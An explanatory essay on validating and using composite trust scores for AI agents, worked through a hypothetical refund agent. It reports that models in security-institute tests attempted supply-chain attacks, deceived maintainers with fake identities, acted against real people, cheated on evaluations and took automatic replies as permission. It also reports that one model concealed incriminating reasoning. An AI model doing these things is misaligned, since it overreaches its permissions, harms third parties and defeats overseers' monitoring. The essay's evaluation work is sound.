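A trust band is useful only if agents in a higher band later make fewer serious mistakes than agents in a lower one. Checking this takes months of records. Simpler tests can reveal a bad score much sooner, because a score that nobody can reproduce, or that changes from week to week, can't predict much.

### Recomputing a published total

Recomputing a total from its parts needs only a calculator. The sample report in Microsoft's calibration guide gives an agent 900 for compliance, 700 for task success, 650 for behaviour and 800 for identity, with a total of 750. The guide's own formula gives

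0.35 × 900 + 0.25 × 700 + 0.25 × 650 + 0.15 × 800 = 772.5.

The guide doesn't explain the gap. The figures may only illustrate the format. The plain average of the first three components is exactly 750, so someone may have left out identity, but this could be a coincidence. The guide also gives a behaviour score of 650, which its own deductions can't produce. It subtracts 200 points for an anomaly and 500 for a quarantine from a maximum of 1,000.

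Both totals fall in the same tier, so the error would not change this agent's label, but a 22.5-point difference could easily change the label of an agent near a cutoff.

A stricter check starts from the saved test records instead of the component scores. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reran each task's grading program five times on the same saved output and got the same verdict every time. The paper also used a language model to sort 1,078 grading checks by how serious a failure would be, with three votes on each. This step was slightly less repeatable. The votes were unanimous for 94.1 percent of the checks, and two independent rounds of voting agreed on 96.8 percent.

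### Repeating the measurement

A score can be reproducible from one set of records and still change when someone collects new ones. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *AgentStripes*. Their scheme places a released version of an agent on one of eight levels according to how well its developers have built in safeguards, and language-model judges rate the evidence. They applied it to 30 public code repositories. 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same when the judges rated the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 stayed the same when the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw.

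The selection matters because a judge receives at most 90,000 characters of an agent's documentation and code. The 27 out of 30 is also less impressive than it looks, because 17 of the 18 agents whose level the scheme could decide were on level one, and a judge that put every agent on level one would be perfectly consistent.

For a score based on behaviour, the shop has to run the agent again. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports two series of runs with one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with five attempts at each task. In the first series, 22 of 87 tasks (25 percent) changed band. In the second, which used 50 of the same 87 tasks, 23 (46 percent) did. At the first series' rate, a random selection of 50 tasks should have included about 13 that changed band.

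Both series included the 15 tasks that the benchmark had originally recorded as passes, and five of them were unstable each time. The whole increase from 25 to 46 percent came from the other tasks, where the unstable share rose from 17 of 72 to 18 of 35. If the underlying rate had been the same in both series, a gap this large would occur by chance only a little more than 1 percent of the time. Something else may have changed between the two series, such as the load on the model provider's servers, but the paper doesn't identify a cause. It reports both figures and treats the stability verdict as a sample.

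Five runs in a row can miss variation that appears only between separate series of runs, so the shop should give the agent its second set of tasks on another day.

The shop should also expect the best scores to fall. Tasks that the benchmark had recorded as passes and that later changed band scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average in the repeats, depending on the model, on a 0-to-1 scale. Recorded failures that changed band scored higher. This is partly because a pass can only change band by moving down. Similarly, if the shop tests ten similar refund agents and picks the one with the highest score, some of that agent's lead is probably luck, and its next score will probably be lower even if the agent hasn't changed.

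### Varying the builder's choices

Suppose agent A scores 95 on task success and 70 on security, while agent B scores 80 and 88. If task success has a weight of *w* and security has the rest, their composites are

A: 95*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 + 25*w*

B: 80*w* + 88(1 − *w*) = 88 − 8*w*.

The two scores are equal when 33*w* = 18, so A leads once *w*, the weight on task success, passes 0.545. With equal weights B wins by 84 to 82.5, and with a weight of 0.6 on task success A wins by 85 to 83.2. A manager who has to pick one agent therefore has to choose a weight. But B is in the shop's Trusted band for every value of *w*, and A is there for any *w* from 0.04 to just under 0.84. Within that range, the choice of weight doesn't affect which permissions the shop grants.

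*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed testing composite indicators of countries with two methods. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the result varies when the builder's choices vary, and sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation comes from each choice.

The refund agent provides a small example. Before the security test, the shop had to make at least four choices that a reasonable person could have made differently:

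- The weight of security could be 0.10 (the sales manager's view), 0.20 (the current weight) or 0.50 (the fraud analyst's view).
- Compliance could be 99 as a plain rate or 90 with anchors.
- Robustness could be 90 as observed or 83.3 with a uniform prior.
- The shop could drop the blank security score and rescale the other weights, or fill it with 0, 50 or a peer average of 80.

These make 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 combinations. The agent is Trusted in 35 of them (73 percent), Supervised in 10 and Autonomous in 3.

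| Treatment of the blank security score | Supervised | Trusted | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it and rescale | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Count it as 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fill in 50 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Fill in 80 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

All the Autonomous results come from leaving out the missing value, and all the Supervised results come from replacing it with 0 or 50. The missing-data rule affects the result more here than the method for scoring compliance or robustness does.

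When there are too many combinations of choices to list, or weights can take any value in a range, the builder draws each choice at random, computes each agent's band and repeats this thousands of times. For example, the builder could draw each weight from between half and one and a half times its current value, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. With 10,000 draws, the share in which an agent keeps its band is accurate to about one percentage point. The builder should publish that share for every agent, because an average would hide the few agents whose band depends on a disputed choice.

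The share depends on which choices the builder considers reasonable, and all of them could be wrong together, so it is not the probability that the band is right. Once the security test gives the refund agent a 10, the builder no longer has to choose how to handle missing data, and 12 combinations remain. The agent is Trusted in eight of them, although it obeyed 18 of 20 malicious messages. It is Supervised in the other four, which all use the fraud analyst's weight.

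A scheme can also be stable because its weights hardly matter. Naik and colleagues combine a weighted score with minimum requirements, and an agent gets whichever level is lower. In their worked example, an invented agent's score reaches level three or four, depending on how they treat one missing rating. The agent gets level two either way, because nobody has shown its safety behaviour in actual runs. In their sample, the requirements, not the weights, decided the levels. This protects the result from arguments about weights, but the requirements then need the same scrutiny, and the researchers say they have not calibrated them either.

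A change in ranking should also be compared with what chance would produce. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-examines a coding benchmark whose tests accept some wrong solutions. Stricter tests rejected 17.7 percent of the typical agent's passing solutions. Correcting the scores reversed the order of eight of 18 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard, but removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise. The correction did matter for larger differences, since it cut the group statistically tied for first place from 23 agents to five.

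### Comparing bands with later incidents

To find out whether the bands predict anything, the shop has to fix the formula and the cutoffs, record each agent's band, and then count what goes wrong afterwards. It also needs to know how many cases are enough. If the true incident rates in two bands are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent cases needed in each band is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

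The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent of comparisons where no real difference exists. The 0.84 gives the comparison an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 1 and 3 percent, the shop needs about 770 cases per band.

| Incident rates in the two bands | Cases needed per band |
|---|---|
| 10 and 30 percent | about 60 |
| 1 and 3 percent | about 770 |
| 1 and 2 percent | about 2,300 |
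| 0.1 and 0.3 percent | about 7,800 |

With 770 cases per band, the shop would expect about eight incidents in one band and 23 in the other. A comparison of two incidents with four provides almost no evidence about whether the bands differ, however many refunds it covers.

These counts assume independent cases, but refunds by the same agent are somewhat correlated. If true incident rates varied by about one percentage point among agents in the better band, the correlation would be about 0.01. With ten agents in each band, the shop would then need about 3,300 refunds per band instead of 770, by the earlier formula for effective counts. With seven agents per band it could never have enough, because the effective count can't exceed 7 / 0.01 = 700. A shop with a dozen agents is therefore unlikely to validate its own bands, and will have to pool records with other shops or rely on someone who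 has them.

Pooling requires records of the exposure behind each incident. Pan and colleagues observe that organisations rarely keep these records, and suggest that incident registries publish the figures. Without them, Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. An agent that handles ten refunds a day would take 33 days to supply its share of the 3,300, and an update during that time would split its record between two agents.

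The score must also be tested on data that wasn't used to set its weights. If a builder adjusts the weights until the bands fit last year's incidents, the fit doesn't show that the score can predict later ones. Kearns found this problem in models that estimate general abilities from benchmark results. Some of them fitted the benchmarks used to build them so closely that they predicted results on other benchmarks less well than a model that allowed for measurement error.

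*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) tests software that predicts from the first part of an agent's run whether the run will succeed. On models that the researchers had kept out of its training, the software made 2,465 predictions of success with an average confidence of 96.6 percent, and 94.6 percent were right. Its 357 predictions of failure had an average confidence of 96.1 percent, but only 85.4 percent were right. If the refund shop blocked every run that such software predicted would fail, about one in seven of the blocked runs would have succeeded, whereas the stated confidence implied one in 25.

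No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared an agent trust score with later incidents in live service. Naik and colleagues say that no evidence supports using their levels to predict incidents, and they propose a validation study.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) has the closest available test. It calculates a readiness index, called PAI, for 12 agent configurations from one set of tests, then gives them a separate exam. Eight failed the exam and four passed. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing configuration has a lower index than a randomly chosen passing one. PAI's AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

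That AUC is nearly perfect, but it rests on very few cases. Eight failing and four passing configurations make 32 pairs. The index put 31 in the right order and tied on one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 31.5 / 32. If one passing configuration had scored below all eight failing ones, the AUC would have been about 0.75. The outcome the index predicted was also just the result of another test. Good results on one test usually go with good results on a similar one, but customers can do things that neither test includes.

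Naik and colleagues cite CLEAR, a composite of cost, speed, task performance, reliability and safety-related checks. CLEAR scores had a 0.83 correlation with 15 enterprise deployment leads' judgments of how ready agents were, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This suggests that the composite reflects what practitioners care about, but it doesn't show that they were right about which agents would fail.

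### When supervision hides the failures

Even a large sample can give the wrong answer if an agent's band affects how many incidents it has. Suppose agents in the Supervised band make the wrong decision on 3 percent of refunds, and agents in the Autonomous band on 1 percent. People check every Supervised refund before payment and catch 80 percent of the errors, but nobody checks the Autonomous ones. Uncaught errors then affect 0.6 percent of Supervised refunds and 1 percent of Autonomous refunds, so the Supervised agents have a lower incident rate even though they make more errors.

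| Band | Wrong decisions | Stopped by a check | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3 percent | 2.4 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Autonomous | 1 percent | none | 1 percent |

The agents are in the correct bands, but the worse agents pay out fewer wrong refunds. A builder who looked only at losses would conclude that the score ranks them backwards.

The records can also mislead in the other direction. If the shop finds wrong refunds only through audits, and audits one Autonomous refund in ten, it will record a rate of 0.1 percent. The Autonomous agents would then look 24 times better than the Supervised ones, whose recorded rate of 2.4 percent comes from the wrong refunds that staff stopped. Complaints from underpaid customers would reveal some of the errors that audits miss, but overpaid customers rarely complain.

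The shop can fix this by counting what the agent decided instead of what happened to the money. It can take a random sample of decisions from each band, equal in size and drawn before any check, and have people grade them without knowing which band they came from. At $2 a check, two samples of 770 cost about $3,100. The requests must also be comparable. If Autonomous agents handle the large, complicated refunds, their errors should be compared with other agents' errors on similar refunds.

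Agents the shop turned away are the hardest to include, because they have no refunds. A score might be very good at keeping out dangerous agents and still be unrelated to incidents among the agents it lets in. Running some rejected agents in shadow mode would give the shop a record for them.

Blind graders can miss a well-made fraud just as the original checkers did, so the shop should also count errors discovered later, using the same waiting period for every trust band.

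### Removing one dimension at a time

If the bands predict incidents, a single dimension may account for all of their predictive power. The builder can check this by removing each dimension in turn, rescaling the other weights and seeing what changes. The results for the refund agent with a security score of 10 are as follows.

| Dimension removed | Composite | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | Trusted |
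| Task success | 69.3 | Supervised |
| Compliance | 66.9 | Supervised |
| Consistency | 74.4 | Trusted |
| Robustness | 72.3 | Trusted |
| Security | 91.2 | Autonomous |

This table shows how each dimension affects the score, but not whether the dimension is useful. Consistency hardly changes this agent's composite because its consistency score is close to its average, but it might determine another agent's band. To test whether a dimension is useful, the builder has to count the failures that the score would miss without it.

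*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* comes closer to this. It applies four checks to tasks. Between a third and a half of the flagged tasks fail only one check and would look clean if that check were left out. On Agents' Last Exam, 34 passes survive regrading and repeated runs, and the two checks that use a language model then reject 15 of those.

The two language-model checks reject none of the eight remaining passes by Claude Opus 5 but seven of the nine by GPT-5.6 Sol. A builder who ran the removal test only on Opus would have dropped both checks as useless.

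More dimensions don't always make a better predictor. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026) compares a composite score for agents with its individual components and with larger versions of the composite. Two components each reached an AUC of 0.859, slightly better than the composite. The composite did better by about 0.10 on PR-AUC, which depends on how many flagged cases are real and how many real cases are flagged. The choice between them depends on whether a team wants a good overall ranking or a short list of cases to investigate. An older, fuller version of the composite and an experimental version with an extra component both did worse than the current one on all four of the paper's measures.

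The shop should therefore compare its composite score with the simplest alternative, such as the violation rate alone. If the violation rate predicts wrong refunds equally well, the shop needs another reason to keep the other dimensions, such as helping staff find out why an agent fails.

This test is most likely to misjudge security. If nobody attacks the refund agent for a year, removing security from the score will not make it miss any incidents, so security will appear to predict nothing. The shop can instead plant its own malicious messages among the live requests, with payments blocked, and count how many each agent obeys. These messages should be new, because a developer may already have fixed how its agent responds to the 20 from the original test.

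## Using the score to decide what an agent may do

The refund agent's composite score of 74.95 can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. The score works best when the shop only needs a rough ranking of agents, or when it can notice a mistake and correct it cheaply.

### Uses the score can support

A composite score is easiest to use for screening candidates. Suppose a shop is choosing among refund agents from 20 developers, and a full security test costs $1,000 per agent. Testing all 20 would cost $20,000, while testing the five with the highest composite scores would cost $5,000. The score doesn't have to be very accurate, because a weak agent in the top five still has to pass the test. The shop is worse off only if the best agent ranks sixth or lower, and then it loses just the difference between that agent and the best of the five.

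The score can also help the shop choose what to audit. Suppose agent A gets 1 percent of its refunds wrong, agent B gets 3 percent wrong, and staff can audit 200 refunds a month. If they split the audits equally, they find about four errors. If they spend all 200 on B, they find about six, but they won't notice if A gets worse. Auditing 160 of B's refunds and 40 of A's finds about five. If the score ranked the agents the wrong way round, staff would audit 160 of A's refunds and 40 of B's and find about three errors, so a poor score wastes some audits but does little other damage.

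A third use of the score is to set an agent's default level of supervision. A mistake here results in a wasted check or a wrong payment, and the shop can see from its records when these accumulate. But stronger evidence has to override the default. A manager with a specific worry should be able to lower an agent's permissions, and a high composite score should never restore permissions that the agent lost by failing a floor.

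The shop can also set an alarm for when the score falls. Because this compares the agent with its own past under the same formula, disputes about the weights matter less and constant measurement errors largely cancel out. But a large drop in one dimension can lower the composite only a little. If compliance drops from 99 to 79, the agent is breaking a rule in 20 more tasks out of every 100, yet the composite falls by only five points, so the shop should set alarms on the individual dimensions too.

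### Decisions that need other evidence

Composite scores should not be used to authorise irreversible actions. The shop demotes an agent only after it makes a mistake, so demotion can only prevent later ones. That is enough when the first mistake costs $100, but not when it destroys something the shop can't replace. An agent that picks the right customer record to delete 99.9 percent of the time still has a 63 percent chance of deleting at least one wrong record over 1,000 deletions.

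The score also doesn't show how well an agent will do a task it wasn't tested on. The refund agent's 500 test tasks include no request to change a supplier's bank details. Its skill with refunds may carry over, but this is a guess about how similar the two jobs are, and testing it on another 500 refunds wouldn't confirm it.

Converting scores from different issuers to the same range doesn't make them comparable. An agent with no record starts in the lowest tier at AWS, at 200 to 600 out of 1,000 at Microsoft, and at 0.40 to 0.60 out of 1 under Hood's draft standard. An unknown agent could look poor or average depending on who scored it. To translate between two issuers' scores, the shop would need a set of agents that both had scored, and the translation would still fail for agents that are strong on a property only one issuer measures.

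A good record also doesn't prove good intentions, in whatever sense an agent has them. An agent may follow the payment rules because its training made it do so everywhere, or because no test offered a tempting way around them, and the log would be the same in either case. The agent's written reasoning may not show which explanation is right. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, is better at controlling its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

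### Severe conduct that an average hides

GPT-6 Astra is also an example of how two tests of the same model can point in opposite directions. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes tests for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The researchers gave the model difficult security exercises in which it had to break into a specified practice system, and other language models simulated the whole environment. The internet appeared reachable, and in the main tests each run began with notes saying that earlier attempts had failed. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse.

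In 29 percent of runs, Astra attempted a supply-chain attack. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project outside the exercise because the target appeared to use that project's software. The rate was 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the team tested on fewer scenarios. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the project's developers.

The 29 percent doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary work, because a language model wrote the scenarios with instructions on which situations were likely to provoke the behaviour. The team ran 100 scenarios five times each, including the ten that had provoked it most often in early tests. Those ten produced 26 attacks in 50 runs, but the rate in the other 90 was still more than a quarter. Souly and colleagues say the main potential limitation of their results is that models may behave differently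 when they detect a test.

OpenAI found the opposite difference between the two models on more ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security vendor Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

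| Test | Astra's compliance | Sol's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding tasks, share without a serious flag | 99.94 | 99.87 |
| AISI's scenarios, share without an attempt to deliver malicious code | 71 | 94 |

Both results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. If one task in 1,000 resembled AISI's scenarios, Astra's attacks would affect about 0.03 percent of its tasks. They would lower its compliance score by 0.03 points and a composite with the shop's weights by less than 0.01 points. A buyer who wants to know about such attacks therefore has to test for them separately and report the result on its own line. The total also hid a difference within the coding tasks, where Socket notes that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, although it had fewer flags overall.

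Agents have done similar things outside simulations. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its security exercises had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. If all 122 runs had belonged to one agent, its compliance score would have been 91.8, above the shop's cutoff for the Autonomous band. Pooling the runs would also have hidden that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model attempted a supply-chain attack on real people.

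The refund agent is unlikely to attack software projects, but the September study is relevant to how it handles approvals. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44 percent of runs. The shop should test whether its agent takes a manager's out-of-office message as approval for a large refund. Better still, the payment system should accept approval only from a staff member's own login, so that a refund can't go through because the agent mistook a message for approval.

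### When a record expires

In the same study, Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the agent's instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. With the same model and tools, the number of attacks in the ten scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. If an owner deleted such a sentence while tidying up the instructions, a score from before the deletion would describe a much safer agent than the one now running.

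Replacing an agent's model with its successor can greatly increase the damage the agent is able to do, and a score earned with the old model can't reflect that increase. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into any company.

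| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What the shop should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Any behaviour may differ | All tests |
| New instructions | One sentence can change conduct | All tests, with fewer tasks after a minor edit |
| New tool | The agent can make mistakes that were impossible before | Security, compliance and any task that uses the tool |
| Wider permission | The same mistake costs more, and attackers have more to gain | Security and the cost calculation |
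| Larger computing budget | The agent may manage harder tasks, including harmful ones | Task success and security |

The last row reflects AISI's finding that raising the compute limit changes the capability that tests measure. An agent that behaves exactly as before may still have too short a record for a wider permission. If the shop raises the payment limit from $100 to $500, the acceptable error rate falls from 2 to 0.4 percent, and 149 refunds without an error are no longer enough.

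AWS retests an agent whenever someone changes its instructions, configuration or tools. The new version has to pass a set of prepared cases, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial case blocks its release. This is a sensible gate, but the design doesn't reset the trust score after a release, so when the new version has completed ten actions, the other 40 in the 50-action window are still the old version's. Because the owner's edits trigger the retest, it also misses changes that a model provider makes under the same product name.

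Expiry costs money. If every edit requires 149 refund checks at $2 each, an owner who edits the instructions weekly spends about $15,500 a year on them. Combining the edits into one monthly release cuts this to about $3,600. For a minor edit, the shop could also keep the old record as a prior with limited weight if the new version passes the security test.

A score also needs an expiry date even if the agent hasn't changed, because its surroundings will. Attackers invent new messages, so a security result from last spring mainly shows how the agent handles the attacks used then.

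### When agents delegate to each other

When one agent hands part of a job to another, the shop has to decide whose permissions apply. Under AWS's lowest-tier rule, if an agent on Probation asks a Trusted one to issue a refund, the refund fails. Without this rule, a less trusted agent could get around its limits by asking a more trusted one for help.

The rule is a good upper limit, but it isn't sufficient. For one thing, errors add up along a chain. Suppose one agent summarises complaints, a second decides on the refund and a third enters the amount. If each gets 2 percent of cases wrong, independently, and none corrects another's mistakes, the chain gets

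1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent

wrong. Each agent is at the shop's limit of 2 percent, but the chain is at almost three times the limit.

Rating a chain of agents by its lowest tier can also hide a weak score on one dimension. The refund agent has a composite of 75 and a security score of 10. If it works with a payment agent that has a composite of 85 and a security score of 95, the lowest tier in the chain is Trusted. If the chain is instead given the lowest score on each dimension, its security score is 10, which fails the shop's floor of 50. The low security score matters because the refund agent could turn an attacker's message into a payment request that looks to the payment agent like an ordinary instruction from another agent.

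Permissions can combine in dangerous ways too. Even if two agents are both in the Trusted band, they can leak customer addresses together when one can read the addresses but not send them out and the other can send email but not read the addresses. The rule also works only if the system detects the delegation. If an agent on Probation writes its request into a shared file and a Trusted agent later reads the file, the log may show only the Trusted agent.

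The rule can also be too strict. If a new agent on Probation does nothing but correct the spelling in a customer letter, the whole chain still drops to read-only access, and staff will look for ways around the rule. The AWS post reports no test of how often either problem occurs.

Hood's draft is weaker on this point. It leaves the decision to whoever receives the score, and one common pattern it describes is refusing to delegate to an agent whose score is below a threshold. This checks the agent receiving the work but not the agent delegating it.

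A fixed chain of agents also meets the definition of an agent, because it is a configuration of models, instructions, tools and permissions. The shop would therefore do better to test the chain as a single agent. Until it has, the chain should get the lowest tier of any agent in it and the lowest score of any of them on each dimension, and it should meet every floor.

### AGTP-TRUST and the credit bureaus

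When agents from different companies work together, they need a way to exchange scores. The latest version of Hood's AGTP-TRUST draft, dated 30 October 2026, specifies how to publish a score, who signs it and how recipients check it, but each issuer chooses its own formula.

The draft rates identity and behaviour separately. An agent's tier shows how well its owner has proved who they are, for example by demonstrating control of a web domain. Tier 1 is for verified owners, Tier 2 for owners whose claim nobody has verified, and Tier 3 for agents still in development. The trust score runs from 0 to 1 and describes behaviour, so a Tier 1 agent can score 0.30 while a Tier 2 agent scores 0.85. This avoids much of the confusion in Microsoft's scheme, where a verified sponsor and good conduct both raise the same number.

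The tier and the trust score still overlap, though. One of the score's five suggested dimensions is provenance, which includes how the owner proved its identity. An issuer that follows the suggestion gives an agent credit for verification twice, once in the tier and once in the score.

The issuer signs the score, its timestamp and any breakdown by dimension together, so nobody can raise the number or attach a new date to an old score without invalidating the signature. The signature proves who issued the score, but the score can still be wrong. Hood acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an issuer can give any score to any agent under that issuer's authority.

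Hood's recommendations on the age of scores are inconsistent. He recommends a maximum age that depends on the action, but he also recommends that issuers refresh scores at least every five minutes for agents that make purchases or delegate with elevated authority.

| Action | Maximum age of the score | Share of time a score refreshed every five minutes is too old |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only query | 24 hours | 0 |
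| Action that changes an outside system | 5 minutes | 0 |
| Delegation with elevated authority | 1 minute | 80 percent |
| Purchase or other financial transaction | 30 seconds | 90 percent |

An issuer can avoid the problem by refreshing more often, but a recent timestamp only shows when the score was calculated. The issuer could recalculate it every 30 seconds from tests that are a year old. The short limits are still useful for spreading news of a serious violation quickly. The draft also has no rule that cancels a score when the owner replaces the model or rewrites the instructions. Because it suggests crediting agents for time in service, an owner has a reason to keep the old registration after replacing the agent behind it.

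The breakdown is optional, and an issuer can mark a dimension as having no value. In Hood's example, an agent has a composite score of 0.78, scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85 on four dimensions, and no value for its reputation among other agents. The four scores average 0.825. The composite might be lower because the weights are unequal or because the missing value counted against the agent, and the recipient can't tell which. Hood advises issuers to publish their formula and weights, which would let the recipient find out.

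That advice conflicts with his comparison to credit bureaus, in which he calls the formula the issuer's intellectual property. The comparison holds for the exchange format, because several issuers can score the same agent and each recipient can decide whose scores to accept, without any of them having to agree on a formula.

The comparison with credit scoring is much weaker as a reason to believe the scores. Credit scores can predict an agreed event, such as a missed loan payment, but agent scores have no such event to predict, and an owner can replace an agent while keeping the same identifier. Agents also have no equivalent of a payment history yet. The draft leaves concrete methods for scoring past behaviour and compliance to later versions, and treats the exchange of ratings between agents as out of scope. A credit bureau that entered this market would bring experience in collecting data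 and handling disputes, but it would have no record of which agents later failed.

### What changes once permissions depend on the score

An accurate trust score can become misleading once it is used to decide which agents may spend money. Owners then have a reason to raise the score by any means available, and the easiest may not be improving the agent.

An owner can raise an agent's score by steering it towards easy tasks. Suppose that, of its 500 tasks, the refund agent completed 340 of the 350 simple ones and 120 of the 150 difficult ones. If it starts handing all the difficult requests to staff, and the shop leaves handovers out of the count, its task success rises from 92 to 97. Its composite rises from 74.95 to 76.2, just past the 76 that AWS's rule requires for promotion to the Trusted band. Handing over difficult requests may be the right thing to do, but the agent hasn't become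 better at the work. The shop can prevent this by assigning requests at random and reporting results separately for simple and difficult ones.

An owner can also shed a bad record by registering the agent again. An agent that got five of its first 100 refunds wrong needs about 420 more without an error to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is below 2 percent. Under a new name, it needs only 149. Under Hood's draft, an agent with a score of 0.30 could return with at least 0.40. Starting every newcomer at the bottom removes the gain in score but not the shorter wait. The shop can prevent the shorter wait by keeping the record with the owner as well as the agent, so that a newly registered agent starts with the owner's earlier failures. This works only if owners can't easily change identity, so the shop has good reason to verify them even though verification reveals little about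 behaviour.

A third way is to improve only what the shop measures. The developer could teach the refund agent to recognise the 20 malicious messages from the security test. This would raise its security score from 10 to 100 and its composite score to 92.95, but a new malicious message might fool it as easily as before. Unmeasured properties can also get worse. If the shop counts every closed request as a success, an agent can raise its task success score by rejecting complicated claims, which denies refunds to customers whose claims are valid.

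Sometimes an agent inflates its score without its owner's help. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Hood recommends giving no weight to anything an agent or owner claims about itself, and making the method public so others can audit it. Publishing the method also shows owners what to optimise, but honest developers couldn't contest a bad score if the formula were secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the dimensions, weights and floors, but keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly.

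### What people do with the number

Staff will make different decisions depending on how the result is presented. A manager who reads "75, Trusted" may let the refund agent pay, while one who sees a security score of 10 probably won't. But a full profile isn't necessarily better for every reader, because someone who wants to approve the agent can cite only the 92 for task success and the 99 for compliance, which is harder to do with a single score. If the result is given as a range, a reader may remember only the middle or the top of it.

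Neither AWS nor Hood reports testing how people use these formats, but a shop can run a small experiment with the records of agents whose later error rates it knows. One group of staff sees only each agent's composite, a second sees the five dimensions, and a third sees the range and the floors. Everyone decides whether each agent may pay refunds unchecked, and the shop counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If one format leads to the right answer 60 percent of the time and another 80 percent, about 80 independent answers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ten people judging eight agents each give 80 answers, but these aren't independent because one cautious person affects eight of them, so the shop would need more people.

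Until the shop has a result, it shouldn't rely on careful reading for safety. If the payment system blocks any agent that has fallen below a required minimum, a manager who looks only at the composite score of 75 can't release the money.

### A report for the refund agent

The shop's report can fit on one page. Two dimensions have fewer than the required 30 independent observations.

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Evidence count | Enough evidence |
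|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.25 | 92 | 500 tasks | Yes |
| Compliance | 0.25 | 99 | 500 tasks | Yes |
| Consistency | 0.15 | 78 | 40 tasks, five runs each | Yes |
| Robustness | 0.15 | 90 | 10 trials | No |
| Security | 0.20 | 10 | 20 messages | No |

For those two dimensions, the shop uses the ends of their 95 percent intervals, which are 59.6 to 98.2 for robustness and 2.8 to 30.1 for security. The composite therefore runs from

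59.45 + 0.15 × 59.6 + 0.20 × 2.8 = 69.0

to

59.45 + 0.15 × 98.2 + 0.20 × 30.1 = 80.2.

The range leaves out the smaller uncertainty in the other three dimensions. The version number and dates below are invented. As in the earlier example, the report assumes that one of the five violations was serious.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, version 7, with its model, instructions, tools and permissions on file |
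| Date of score | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or any change to the configuration |
| Decision | May it pay refunds of up to $100 without a check? |
| Composite | 69 to 80, provisional |
| Coverage | 0.65 |
| Band | Supervised, based on the lower end of the range |
| Security floor of 50 | Failed, since even the top of the interval is only 30 |
| Limit of zero serious violations | Failed, with one in 500 tasks |
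| Error rate below 2 percent | Not shown, since 2.1 percent is still possible at 95 percent confidence |
| Permitted uses | Reading orders, preparing refunds for a person to approve, comparison with refund agents that the shop has scored in the same way |
| Uses not permitted | Paying refunds unchecked, cancelling subscriptions, deleting records, approving another agent's request |

The answer to the shop's question is no, mainly because the agent fails both floors. It would fail them even if its composite were 90.

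Before the agent can pay refunds on its own, its developer has to fix how it handles malicious messages. The fix will probably change the instructions or the model, which would make the agent version 8 and cancel the rest of its record too. The shop should therefore test version 8 on at least 30 new malicious messages first, because if it fails those, there is no need to repeat the other 500 tasks.
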